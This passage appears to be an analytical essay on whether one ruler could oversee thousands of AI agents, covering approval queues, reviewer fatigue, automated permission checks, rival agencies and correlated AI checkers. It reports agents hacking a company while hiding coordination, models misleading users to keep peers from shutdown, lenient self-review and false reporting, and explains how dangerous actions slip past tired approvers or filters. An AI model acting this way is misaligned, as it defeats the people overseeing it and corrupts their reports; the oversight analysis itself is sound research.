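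AI might weaken the case for uniformity, since an AI agent could work with a hundred local systems of measurement as easily as with one. This helps only if the ruler lets agents make the decisions, because a ruler who makes them personally still has just as much reason to want every province to be the same.

### AI as a source of disturbances

Chin and colleagues use Ashby's law to explain how people could lose control because of AI even if no AI system escaped or seized power. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and they list insufficient variety as one of four ways to lose it. The others are an inability to set goals, conflict between goals at different levels, and a breakdown in sensing, deciding or acting.

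Their account distinguishes what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will actually do (its effective variety). An army may have enough soldiers to stop an attack but station them in the wrong place. A system can also be too slow or lack reach. Or it can face too many small problems at once, like a company that can answer one request for records but not a thousand. A ruler who makes decisions personally is most likely to fail in this last way.

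AI can increase variety on both sides. It lets people without training write software, but it also makes false evidence easy to produce, while courts still have to take the time to check it. Organizations can misjudge the balance. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it cut its workforce. It later said it had gone too far and began hiring again. In the extreme case that Chin and colleagues describe, AI creates more variety than any human institution can handle.

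A ruler's opponents would have AI too, unless the ruler monopolized it. Smugglers, tax evaders and foreign governments could try more schemes faster, so the ruler would need some of the new capacity to keep up with them.

Chin and colleagues also warn that strict control over subordinates often reduces their effective variety. If a delivery company allows its drivers no discretion, they will make fewer unauthorized detours, but they will also fail to deliver more parcels when a road closes. A ruler who made AI agents ask before departing from their instructions would face the same tradeoff.

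## One human approver and machine-speed work

A ruler could try to control AI agents by acting as their approver, the person who must consent before an action can go ahead. The agents would propose actions and the ruler would only say yes or no, which takes less time than working out the orders personally. But an agent's work stops while it waits for an answer, and agents can produce requests far faster than one person can read them. People who approve many requests also tend to stop reading them closely.

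### Why a busy approver causes long delays

In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, an approver is like a clerk at a counter. Requests arrive at an average rate of λ an hour, and the approver can handle μ an hour. If λ is greater than μ, the backlog keeps growing. If λ is smaller, the backlog stays finite, but delays can still be long.

The simplest model assumes that requests arrive at random and that the time each one takes varies randomly around an average. The approver is then busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time, and the chance that exactly *n* requests are waiting or under review is (1 − ρ)ρ<sup>*n*</sup>. The average number is ρ/(1 − ρ), which equals λ/(μ − λ). By a result called Little's law, this number is also λ times the average time a request spends in the system. Dividing by λ gives that time:

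1/(μ − λ).

For an approver who can make 60 decisions an hour, the results are:

| Requests an hour | Share of time the approver is busy | Average number waiting or under review | Average time until a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 9 | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 19 | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 59 | 1 hour |

An increase from 54 requests an hour to 59 adds 9 percent to the work but makes the average delay six times as long, because an approver who is almost always busy has little spare time to catch up after a rush. These delays are long-run averages, which the queue would take many days to reach at 59 requests an hour. Delays would be shorter if the ruler began each morning with no requests waiting.

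Better briefings from AI would raise μ, but they could still make the queue longer. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that uses AI on some of its tasks. The average task takes less human time, but errors that slip through review come back as extra work, so a few tasks take much longer. In an invented example, 50 requests arrive an hour, each takes exactly one minute, and a request waits an average of 2.5 minutes before the ruler gets to it. If AI cuts 98 percent of the requests to 30 seconds but the other 2 percent take 15 minutes, the average handling time falls to 47 seconds, yet the average wait rises to 5.8 minutes because everything behind a long case has to wait for it.

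### Ten thousand agents

Suppose that 10,000 agents each send the ruler one request an hour. In ten hours they send 100,000 requests. A ruler who spends a minute on each answers 600 in that time, or 0.6 percent, and would need about 167 ten-hour days to answer them all. To answer them all within the same ten hours, the ruler could spend only about a third of a second on each.

The ruler could slow the agents down. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that maximum, the organization should delay the work, pause less important agents or add reviewers. With a single approver, this limit would allow no more than 60 of the 10,000 agents to run.

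The ruler's share of decisions shrinks as the workforce grows, as the earlier formula implies. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that this share must fall at the same rate as demand for review rises. If the number of requests doubled every year, the ruler's 0.6 percent would fall below 0.02 percent in five years.

### Whether approvers read what they approve

So far we have assumed that the ruler gives every request a full minute of thought, but experience with AI agents suggests that people often don't. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output without checking it. Another is approval fatigue, in which repeated requests wear down people's attention until they approve out of habit.

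Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that the figure was 97 percent by August 2026. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate does not prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them, so they were evidently willing to reject something they had read.

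Anthropic also tested people's attention by hiring 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replacing one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most human approval with an automated check. The testers also had no projects at risk, so people protecting something they cared about might do better. Even so, the fall from 17 to 5 percent suggests that a ruler who plans to review 600 requests a day would catch a smaller share of the dangerous ones as the day went on.

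An approver cannot judge some requests from their wording. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a user who approves running a setup script approves whatever the script contains, just as a ruler who signs a regional budget approves every item in it.

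Actions that are harmless alone can also be dangerous in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information an approver needs may not be in the action being approved. A ruler might approve fuel for one regiment, leave for another and a road closure near the palace without noticing that together they expose the capital to a coup.

Refusing an agent's request can take more time than approving it. A refusal blocks only one action, so the approver may also have to explain the objection to keep the agent from trying other actions with the same problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests while the agent kept trying other ways of doing the task. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent was still staying within the intended limit.

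### Operators under time pressure

Military officers who supervise automated systems have the same problem with much less time. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on human operators, some of it from outside the armed forces. More automation usually improves routine performance and reduces operators' workload, but it also leaves them less aware of what is happening, so they recover less well when the automation fails. People who only monitor a system notice failures later, then need time to work out its state. In studies of people supervising remote systems or several things at once, the time available to intervene is among the best predictors of whether they succeed, and often matters more than experience.

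Richard and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined system that constantly reassigns tasks among military units. The faster the system produces recommendations, the more each officer must check, and officers have the least time for each one when the fighting is most intense. Their approval rate would rise if the system became more reliable or if they stopped paying attention, so the rate alone can't show whether their supervision works.

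Reid and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to add known errors to the requests and count how many the reviewers catch. A ruler could arrange this too, but somebody would have to prepare convincing errors and be willing to tell the ruler the result.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of AI agents often stop approving each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with about 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

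This is a sensible way to save attention, but it is hard to extend to a state. A developer can watch a few agents, but a ruler with 10,000 cannot see most of what they do. Interrupting also works best when somebody can undo the damage. Only 0.8 percent of the actions that Anthropic sampled from its business customers' agents appeared irreversible, but the share would probably be larger for a government that arrests people or moves troops. In the same sample, people had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many.

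### Approving in batches

A ruler with 600 minutes and 100,000 requests could review them in groups of 167, spending a minute on each group. This suits requests that are alike, such as identical repairs to 167 schools. But early requests have to wait for the group to fill, and a bad request is easier to miss among 166 good ones.

Grouping by purpose works better than grouping by date. A plan is a batch of related actions, and the 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people examine plans more critically than single commands. A plan can also reveal a dangerous combination of steps that no single step would show. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that AI companies are already moving beyond simple approval and rejection to methods that include reviewing plans in advance and letting people change a proposed action. The ruler still has to trust the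 agents to follow the plan, and a plan for a hospital reform, say, might take hours to read.

### Random samples and flags

Another way to save time is to review 600 requests chosen at random and let the rest go ahead. If ten of the 100,000 are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.006)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.058,

or about 6 percent. To have a 90 percent chance, the ruler would need to review about 20,600 requests, which would take more than a month. If the ruler were no more alert than Anthropic's testers, the chance of actually stopping one of the ten would be only about 0.8 percent. A small sample is more useful for estimating how well the agents generally follow orders, as in the earlier calculation with 100 cases.

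The ruler could instead review only the requests that a filter flags as risky. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes supervising many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention. In this view, an agent needs a rule for when to pause and ask, like the one given earlier for subordinates.

Anthropic's tests of its automated check suggest how much flagging can help. The full system mistakenly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of a small set of 52 actions in which an agent had really gone too far. At those rates, it would flag about 400 of the harmless requests and eight of the ten bad ones. The ruler could review all 408 in under seven hours, which is a far better result than random sampling gives.

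A more cautious filter would overload the ruler again. The first stage of Anthropic's system, used alone, misses only 6.6 percent of the bad actions but also flags 8.5 percent of the ordinary ones. The ruler would have to review about 8,500 ordinary requests, which is 14 days of work. So how strict the filter can be depends on how much the ruler can review, as well as on the danger. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes making this adjustment automatically, so that when human reviewers are short of time, the system accepts more errors and refers fewer cases to them.

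Flagging also gives much of the decision to whoever writes the filter's rules. In the example, about 99,600 requests go ahead without the ruler seeing them because no filter rule stopped them. People can disagree widely about where to draw the line. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model judge 125 actions by coding agents while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. A ruler would see 80 of the 125 actions under the cautious reviewer's standards and only 38 under the pragmatic one's. The ruler could write the rules personally, but would rarely hear about the cases those rules missed.

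Sending the ruler everything could be worse still. In a simulation, Turan assumed that a human reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes less reliable with each one after that. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64 percent of actions, 42 percent of the dangerous ones did. Turan did not measure this fatigue pattern in people, so the exact percentages mean little. The simulation also tested hiding a malicious action among 50 harmless ones. With a filter that referred most routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action had a 40 percent chance of approval. A minister could exploit the ruler's fatigue in the same way, by sending something questionable at the end of a long day under a pile of routine papers.

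### Standing orders with limits

A ruler can decide some matters in advance, for instance by letting agents spend up to a fixed sum on medicines and forbidding them to sell land. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software experience. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent tried 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an AI reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

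The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. They also stopped about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than approving every action did. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. Stalin's reluctance to bind himself with rules had a political purpose, but these people had no such motive and still preferred to decide case by case.

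Other people write rules that are much too broad. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let the agent run some commands without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. Such a rule saves users a great deal of attention, but they give up most of their control over the agent.

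Good standing orders need limits that match what the ruler cares about. A spending limit and a list of approved suppliers would not stop an agent from misleading the public about prices, because neither covers honesty. The ruler has to anticipate such problems or correct the orders after something goes wrong. This takes time too, but one correction can settle thousands of later cases.

### Letting others approve

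The ruler could also hire more approvers. At 60 decisions an hour each, 167 people could just keep up with 10,000 agents, and a few more would keep the queue short. The ruler would then have a department of officials who each made 600 decisions a day, with the same risk of fatigue. They would decide what the agents could do, and the ruler would have to find time to check them.

AI approvers don't get tired in this way. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands the testers faced, and it did equally well in long and short sessions. It stopped 800 commands that the testers let through, while the testers stopped six that it missed. For routine work, an AI approver looks like a large improvement on a distracted person.

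In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, however, the automated check recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to erase its history. The same kind of mistake matters to a ruler, who may order a governor to restore calm in a province without agreeing to mass arrests. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

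People may also have little influence over how an AI approver judges requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often make users choose between constant permission prompts and an AI reviewer that they can barely control. A ruler could presumably have a custom reviewer built, but would have to spend time explaining what it should refuse.

### What the law expects of human review

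From December 2027 at the earliest, the European Union's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this requirement fits AI agents poorly because it assumes people can understand in real time what a system is doing and can stop or reverse it. Agents may act too fast for people to follow or stop, and some of their actions can't be reversed. An automatic emergency stop has a similar weakness, because someone has to specify in advance what should trigger it. The paper adds that close supervision is expensive and removes much of the benefit of having agents work on their own.

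Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, likewise conclude that agents' speed and volume exceed the span of control of the person legally responsible for them. They cite Kolt's earlier conclusion that human oversight alone is not an adequate solution. They propose that the responsible person write rules in advance, which software would apply before each action, much as an investor sets prices at which to buy and sell shares. Only cases that the rules cannot settle would go to that person. They are promoting a system of their own design, but they acknowledge that it cannot ensure that the person thinks carefully about those cases.

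### Nuclear weapons: one approver, one rare decision

A single approver does work in one very dangerous part of government. The US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, without the agreement of Congress or the defence secretary. A military aide carrying a briefcase of prepared attack options is always near the president. To order a strike, the president would consult senior advisers if time allowed, choose an option and read out a code to prove their identity. Launch crews would then receive a short coded message, and the first missiles could leave within minutes.

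No president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, so λ, the arrival rate in the queueing model, is almost zero, and a launch decision would not have to wait behind another one. Planners have chosen the targets and worked out the options in advance, and nobody could mistake the request for a routine one. The system also stays safe if the president does nothing, because no missile should launch without the order. By contrast, a developer may see hundreds of permission requests in a day that look alike, and approving them is the quickest way to get back to work.

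One person's attention is barely enough even for the decision to launch nuclear weapons. If warning systems reported incoming missiles, the US president might have less than ten minutes to decide. In January 1995, Russian officers thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile and alerted Boris Yeltsin through his nuclear briefcase. Yeltsin had only minutes to consider the warning and had to rely on what his subordinates told him. President Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him in time.

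The president also approves very little of what the nuclear forces do. Crews maintain missiles, submarines go on patrol and planners revise the attack options without asking the White House about each step. The planners' work limits the president's choices. The first unified American war plan, finished in 1960, centered on one enormous attack, and John F. Kennedy's administration had it rewritten to offer more options.

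A ruler with millions of AI agents could reserve a few decisions in the same way, such as starting a war or dismissing a general, and let the agents handle the rest. This would take little of the ruler's time. It would work for a nuclear launch because the order is a single, unmistakable step. But a conventional war can begin with a series of smaller steps, such as moving troops to a border or boarding a foreign ship, and the fighting might start before any agent asked for permission to go to war.

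## Rival agencies as a check on subordinates

A ruler who personally approves only a few decisions still needs to find out when subordinates mishandle the rest. One way is to have two bodies watch the same matter and reward each for exposing the other. The ruler pays for the work twice but gets information that neither body would volunteer about itself. If a railway ministry reports that it has repaired 500 locomotives and a separate inspectorate can find only 300, the ruler can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about locomotives.

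Disagreements between the two bodies also show a busy ruler what to investigate. But agreement is reassuring only if the two have not made the same mistake or colluded. A ministry that gains a great deal by lying can offer its inspectors a share, so exposing the lie has to be worth more to them than the ministry can pay for their silence.

### Gosplan and the control commissions

Soviet ministers answered to Stalin for output, so he had little reason to believe what they told him about it. Gregory and Harrison describe Gosplan, the state planning agency, as his solution. Its leaders had to report honestly on the people responsible for making the economy succeed, but did not share that responsibility. Gosplan had about 900 staff in the early 1930s, when each major industrial ministry had more than 10,000.

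Gosplan's officials refused to decide which customer should get which product, on the grounds that Gosplan was not a supply organization. They were partly being cautious, since Stalin had purged the agency around 1930. But refusing also removed a reason to lie. If they had allocated steel themselves, they would have wanted to hide any that went to the wrong place.

A change of job could quickly change what an official told Stalin, even if the official remained just as loyal. Sergo Ordzhonikidze led the campaign against disloyal factory managers as head of the party's control commission, then became their ardent defender after he took over heavy industry. Kaganovich spoke for the general interest while he oversaw transport for the party, but demanded more rails and investment once he was the transport minister.

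Stalin relied on other agencies besides Gosplan to monitor his subordinates. In 1930 he proposed a standing commission whose only job would be to check whether officials had carried out the centre's decisions. Gregory describes party offices, state bodies, military inspectors and the secret police all monitoring the same orders. Local party officials were poor monitors because they wanted the factories in their own region to do well. In the Gorky region, for example, the local party argued on behalf of timber producers who wanted their 1935 target cut by 8 percent. In 1934 the leadership had centralized the party and state control commissions, which were supposed to be independent of such local interests.

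Harrison (2003), in *Command and Collapse*, writes that Stalin reacted severely to any hint that officials were colluding, and that in the mid-1930s he gave the security police the job of monitoring the monitors. The police then carried out the Great Terror. Stalin also had two successive police chiefs shot, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov.

### The fall of Voznesensky

Voznesensky, who ran Gosplan in the 1940s, depended entirely on Stalin's trust. The ministers had good reason to resent him, because he told Stalin what they preferred to hide. Early in 1949 the State Supply Committee, split off from Gosplan a year before, reported that Gosplan had set industry too low a target for the first quarter. Stalin dismissed Voznesensky that March and had him shot in 1950.

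In a sense the system had worked as Stalin intended, since one agency had exposed another, and the charge may even have had some substance. But Voznesensky's rivals needed to persuade Stalin only once, and a useful exposure and an intrigue both reached him as one agency's complaint about another. He could tell them apart only by checking the figures himself or trusting someone else to do it.

### What the rivalry cost in attention

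Rival agencies hide information from each other. Ministries withheld figures from Gosplan on grounds of national security, and in April 1933 Gosplan complained that the ministries' plans were too incomplete to use. Some large enterprises near Moscow told Gosplan's representatives that they had not seen an annual plan for years.

The agencies also fought over who could supervise whom, and the one with more influence with Stalin often won. After Kaganovich became transport minister in 1935, outside supervision of his ministry almost stopped. When he and Ordzhonikidze quarrelled with Molotov over investment, Molotov wanted them to take their complaints to the Council of Ministers, but they went to Stalin instead.

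Stalin and his colleagues therefore had to settle these disputes on top of the questions that officials sent up to avoid blame. In October 1935 the heavy industry ministry proposed raising its output by 19.7 percent, and Gosplan demanded at least 28 percent. The ministry offered 26 percent in return for another 1.5 billion roubles of investment, and the Politburo gave it half the money. The head of Gosplan, the timber minister and the fuel commissioner spent a meeting on the Gorky timber dispute, where they left the target unchanged and gave the region fifty more tractors. According to Gregory, most of this bargaining concerned fairly small differences, so the rivalry produced many disputes that were hardly worth a leader's time.

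### Parallel armies and divided secret police

Rulers have used the same method to protect themselves from their own soldiers. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Each ruler kept a second armed force beside the regular army, filled sensitive posts through ties of family, tribe or sect, and ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another. The second force only had to be able to fight whatever disloyal units could reach the capital, not defeat the whole army.

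Using rival agencies to watch each other takes little of the ruler's time while it works, because plotters have to hide from several organizations that would all benefit from catching them. But a force that can stop a coup may also be able to attempt one. In 1984 Rifaat al-Assad, who commanded the force that protected the Syrian regime, used it to challenge his brother, President Hafez al-Assad, after the president fell ill.

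Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2016), in *Dictators and Their Secret Police*, argues that dividing the secret police makes them worse at gathering intelligence. When several agencies compete for the ruler's favour, no single chief can easily seize power, but each agency keeps what it knows to itself. Police who cannot tell opponents from bystanders arrest and kill more people. Greitens contrasts Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek's government unified its overlapping agencies in the 1950s and violence later fell, with the Philippines, where Ferdinand Marcos divided his agencies and violence rose. The two countries differed in many other ways, but the mechanism is plausible.

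Rivalry between agencies also adds to the ruler's work. When agencies refuse to share information with each other, only the ruler's office receives all their reports, so the person with the least time has to combine them. An AI system could do this in minutes without the agencies' ever speaking to one another. That would spare the ruler much of this extra work, but whoever controlled the system would know everything the ruler had meant to keep divided among the agencies.

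### Inspection and complaints

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish two ways for a legislature to supervise officials. In "police patrols", it inspects a sample of an agency's work, looking for violations. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to discover violations and complain about them, and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that the US Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, and that critics who saw few patrols mistook this preference for neglect of oversight. Legislators on patrol spend most of their time examining proper conduct and can still miss the violations that matter to voters. Fire alarms take up almost none of their time until someone complains.

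Alarms appeal strongly to a ruler who can make about 75 decisions a day, but they work only if the people harmed know what has happened, can reach the ruler and dare to try. In Qinghai, the survivor's letter came only after the killings. Some offences, such as a coup that a few officers are still planning, also have no victim who would notice, so a ruler needs patrols to find them even if alarms are enough for potholes. A rival agency can both patrol and raise alarms, and it is harder to silence than a villager, but some of its alarms may be false.

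AI makes patrols much cheaper. Harrison argues that the telegraph, typewriter and filing cabinet once did the same, but that output became harder to measure as services and quality came to matter more. On this account, centralized monitoring worked best between about 1870 and 1970. AI could again make records cheaper to read, but it would not make a school's quality any easier to measure.

A recent investigation shows how using AI to examine other AI can save labour, but also why its findings are hard to trust. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, coordinating through an unauthorized message board. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the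 agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long, and that the investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse the evidence. They could not be sure that its analysis of the agents was truthful.

False alarms are another drawback, because someone would have to sort them from the real catches. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary, reports a study in which AI models caught about 98 percent of one kind of cheating by agents but raised three false alarms for every two real catches.

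### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A ruler could answer such doubts by having several AI checkers review everything. If each of three checkers misses 20 percent of faults, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8 percent, of faults.

Now suppose that 30 percent of each checker's misses have a cause that all three share, such as a gap in their training data. Those shared misses are 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent, of all faults. The other misses, 14 percent for each checker, rarely coincide. If *q* is the share that each checker misses, β the part of those misses with a shared cause and *n* the number of checkers, the share that escapes everyone is roughly

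β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]<sup>*n*</sup>,

which comes to about 6.3 percent. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Ten independent checkers would let through about one fault in ten million, but ten that shared 30 percent of their misses would still let through 6 percent. This is a good deal better than the 20 percent that one checker misses, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the first two or three.

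Existing AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

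The loss can be put as a number of independent votes. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they are worth about

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent judges would have all failed on fewer than one. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. The result was much the same on a different kind of task, however, and Kohli's equivalent figures for human judges were between 4.0 and 5.8.

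Forecasting is closer to what a ruler needs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Replacing rival human agencies with rival AI models could therefore make a ruler's advisers much more likely to make the same mistakes, even if different companies built the models.

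### Whether AI agents report one another

Rivalry also fails if the watchers don't report what they see. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Many recognized that the hacking had nothing to do with their assignment. One reasoned that it should continue because its peers were hacking too. Nobody had assigned these agents to watch each other, so this was not a test of rival agencies, but it shows that misconduct can go unreported even when many agents witness it.

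Some models actively protect others. Potter and colleagues tested eight leading models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* and found that all of them sometimes tried to keep another AI model from being shut down by misleading users or disobeying instructions, although nobody had told them to protect it. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* replicated the study with five of the models and found an effect in the same direction, but did not confirm its size. It also found that models shielded human colleagues from dismissal about as often, so this does not look like a special loyalty to other AIs. Whatever the motive, a ruler's AI inspector may go easy on a failing human official as well as a failing AI agent.

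A milder problem arises when models review their own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judged an action they had just taken more leniently than the same action presented in a fresh context. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code. Simply telling a model that it was the author did not have this effect. A ruler could therefore avoid much of the bias by having a new copy of the model review the work, though the copy would still miss the kinds of errors that the original misses.

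Developers can train agents to report their own scheming. In work by Lee and colleagues, described in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), this training reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. A hotline now also encourages agents to report each other, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026).

Competing agents may report each other too often. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated markets in which agents could report rivals for breaking the rules, and any report removed the accused. Badly behaved agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors, and in two of the three simulations well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. Some of the bad agents had learned to behave badly from unrelated training and worked out this tactic on their own. In the third simulation, where the agents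 fished from a shared lake, those same agents reported mostly real offenders, because overfishing by others hurt them too.

The ministers who turned on Voznesensky had a similar motive, and Stalin had no reliable record of who had accused whom falsely. A ruler with AI agents could keep such a record. Ye and Steinhardt's best method tracked each agent's reliability over time and punished repeated false reports more and more heavily. It removed half as many innocent agents as the simple rule while catching the same share of guilty ones. But someone has to establish which reports were false, and in the simulations another AI model did this. If that model shared the agents' blind spots, the record would contain the same errors.

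### Where to find an independent checker

Buying models from different companies helps less than one would expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how well three strong models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors were correlated at 0.56, so a majority vote was right only 93.3 percent of the time. Three equally accurate models with independent errors would have reached about 98 percent.

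When Hossain and colleagues added five small, openly available models to six strong ones, the group was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9 for the strong models alone. The combined group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the best three models on that test, but more accurate on another. On an important matter, a ruler might accept a possible small loss of accuracy in return for more independence, much as a minister might ask a junior official who had not attended the same meetings.

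Giving the judges different evidence may help more than using different models. In these experiments all the judges read the same material. Weighing the grain in a few hundred randomly chosen barns could have exposed the false harvest reports of 1958, but having more models read those reports would not have. A ruler who wants independent checks should probably spend more on separate sources of information than on a fourth or fifth model.

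This check also depends on who owns the rival systems. Stalin could keep Gosplan small and dismiss its head in a day, but a ruler who relies on outside developers for rival systems has to leave those developers some power. If the ruler takes over the developers, a single team may end up building both the agents and their inspectors.

### Who settles the disagreements

Independent checkers disagree more often than checkers that tend to make the same errors, and each disagreement needs a decision. Suppose two AI checkers each give a yes or no on 10,000 matters a day, and each is wrong with probability *p* = 0.08. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, they disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ) of the matters and are both wrong on a share *p*<sup>2</sup> + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

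| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Disagreements a day | Matters on which both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,472 | 64 |
| 0.56 | 648 | 476 |
| 1 | 0 | 800 |

The pair of agencies that never disagrees gives the ruler the least trouble but is the most dangerous, because no dispute reveals its errors. With the independent pair, the ruler misses only 64 errors but faces about twenty times as many disputes as someone making 75 decisions a day could settle.

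A third checker could break the ties, so that no disputes would have to reach the ruler. Judging by Hossain and colleagues' three strong models, about 670 of the 10,000 decisions would still be wrong. The ruler could instead examine a random sample of the disputes, or only those with high stakes, but someone would have to rank the disputes to find the high-stakes ones.

Whoever settles disputes between rival agencies gains power. Gregory and Harrison explain Stalin's rise partly by the Politburo's need for someone to settle its disputes, which Stalin, more ambitious and brutal than his rivals, was ready to do. An AI arbiter may not have that ambition, but it would still decide most of what the ruler's agencies disagreed about, and the ruler would know of those disagreements mainly from the arbiter's own account.

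## Who decides when an AI filters what the ruler sees

A ruler who cannot direct a million AI agents or settle all their disputes could instead direct a single AI deputy. The deputy would read every report, run all the other agents and bring the ruler only the matters that seemed to need the ruler's attention. This is the strongest reply to the sceptical argument, because it accepts that one person's attention is fixed and requires very little of it. Whether the ruler would still be directing the state depends on who really decides when the ruler has the right to decide but the deputy has the information.

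### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They remark that a country's president has real authority over only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

Suppose a ruler wants to build a port and asks a minister to propose a site. At first all the sites look alike to both, and some would be disastrous, so an uninformed ruler would rather build nothing than pick one blindly. Both then investigate. Each learns either everything about the sites or nothing, and more effort raises the chance of learning. An informed minister proposes his or her favourite site, perhaps one near home. An informed ruler picks the best site whatever the minister proposes. But an uninformed ruler accepts the proposal, because the minister's favourite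 benefits the ruler on average, so the minister has real authority even though the ruler could have refused.

Let *E* be the chance that the ruler learns about the sites and *e* the chance that the minister does. The best site is worth *B* to the ruler, and the minister's favourite is worth a share *k* of that on average. Before subtracting the effort of investigating, the ruler can expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *k* × *B*.

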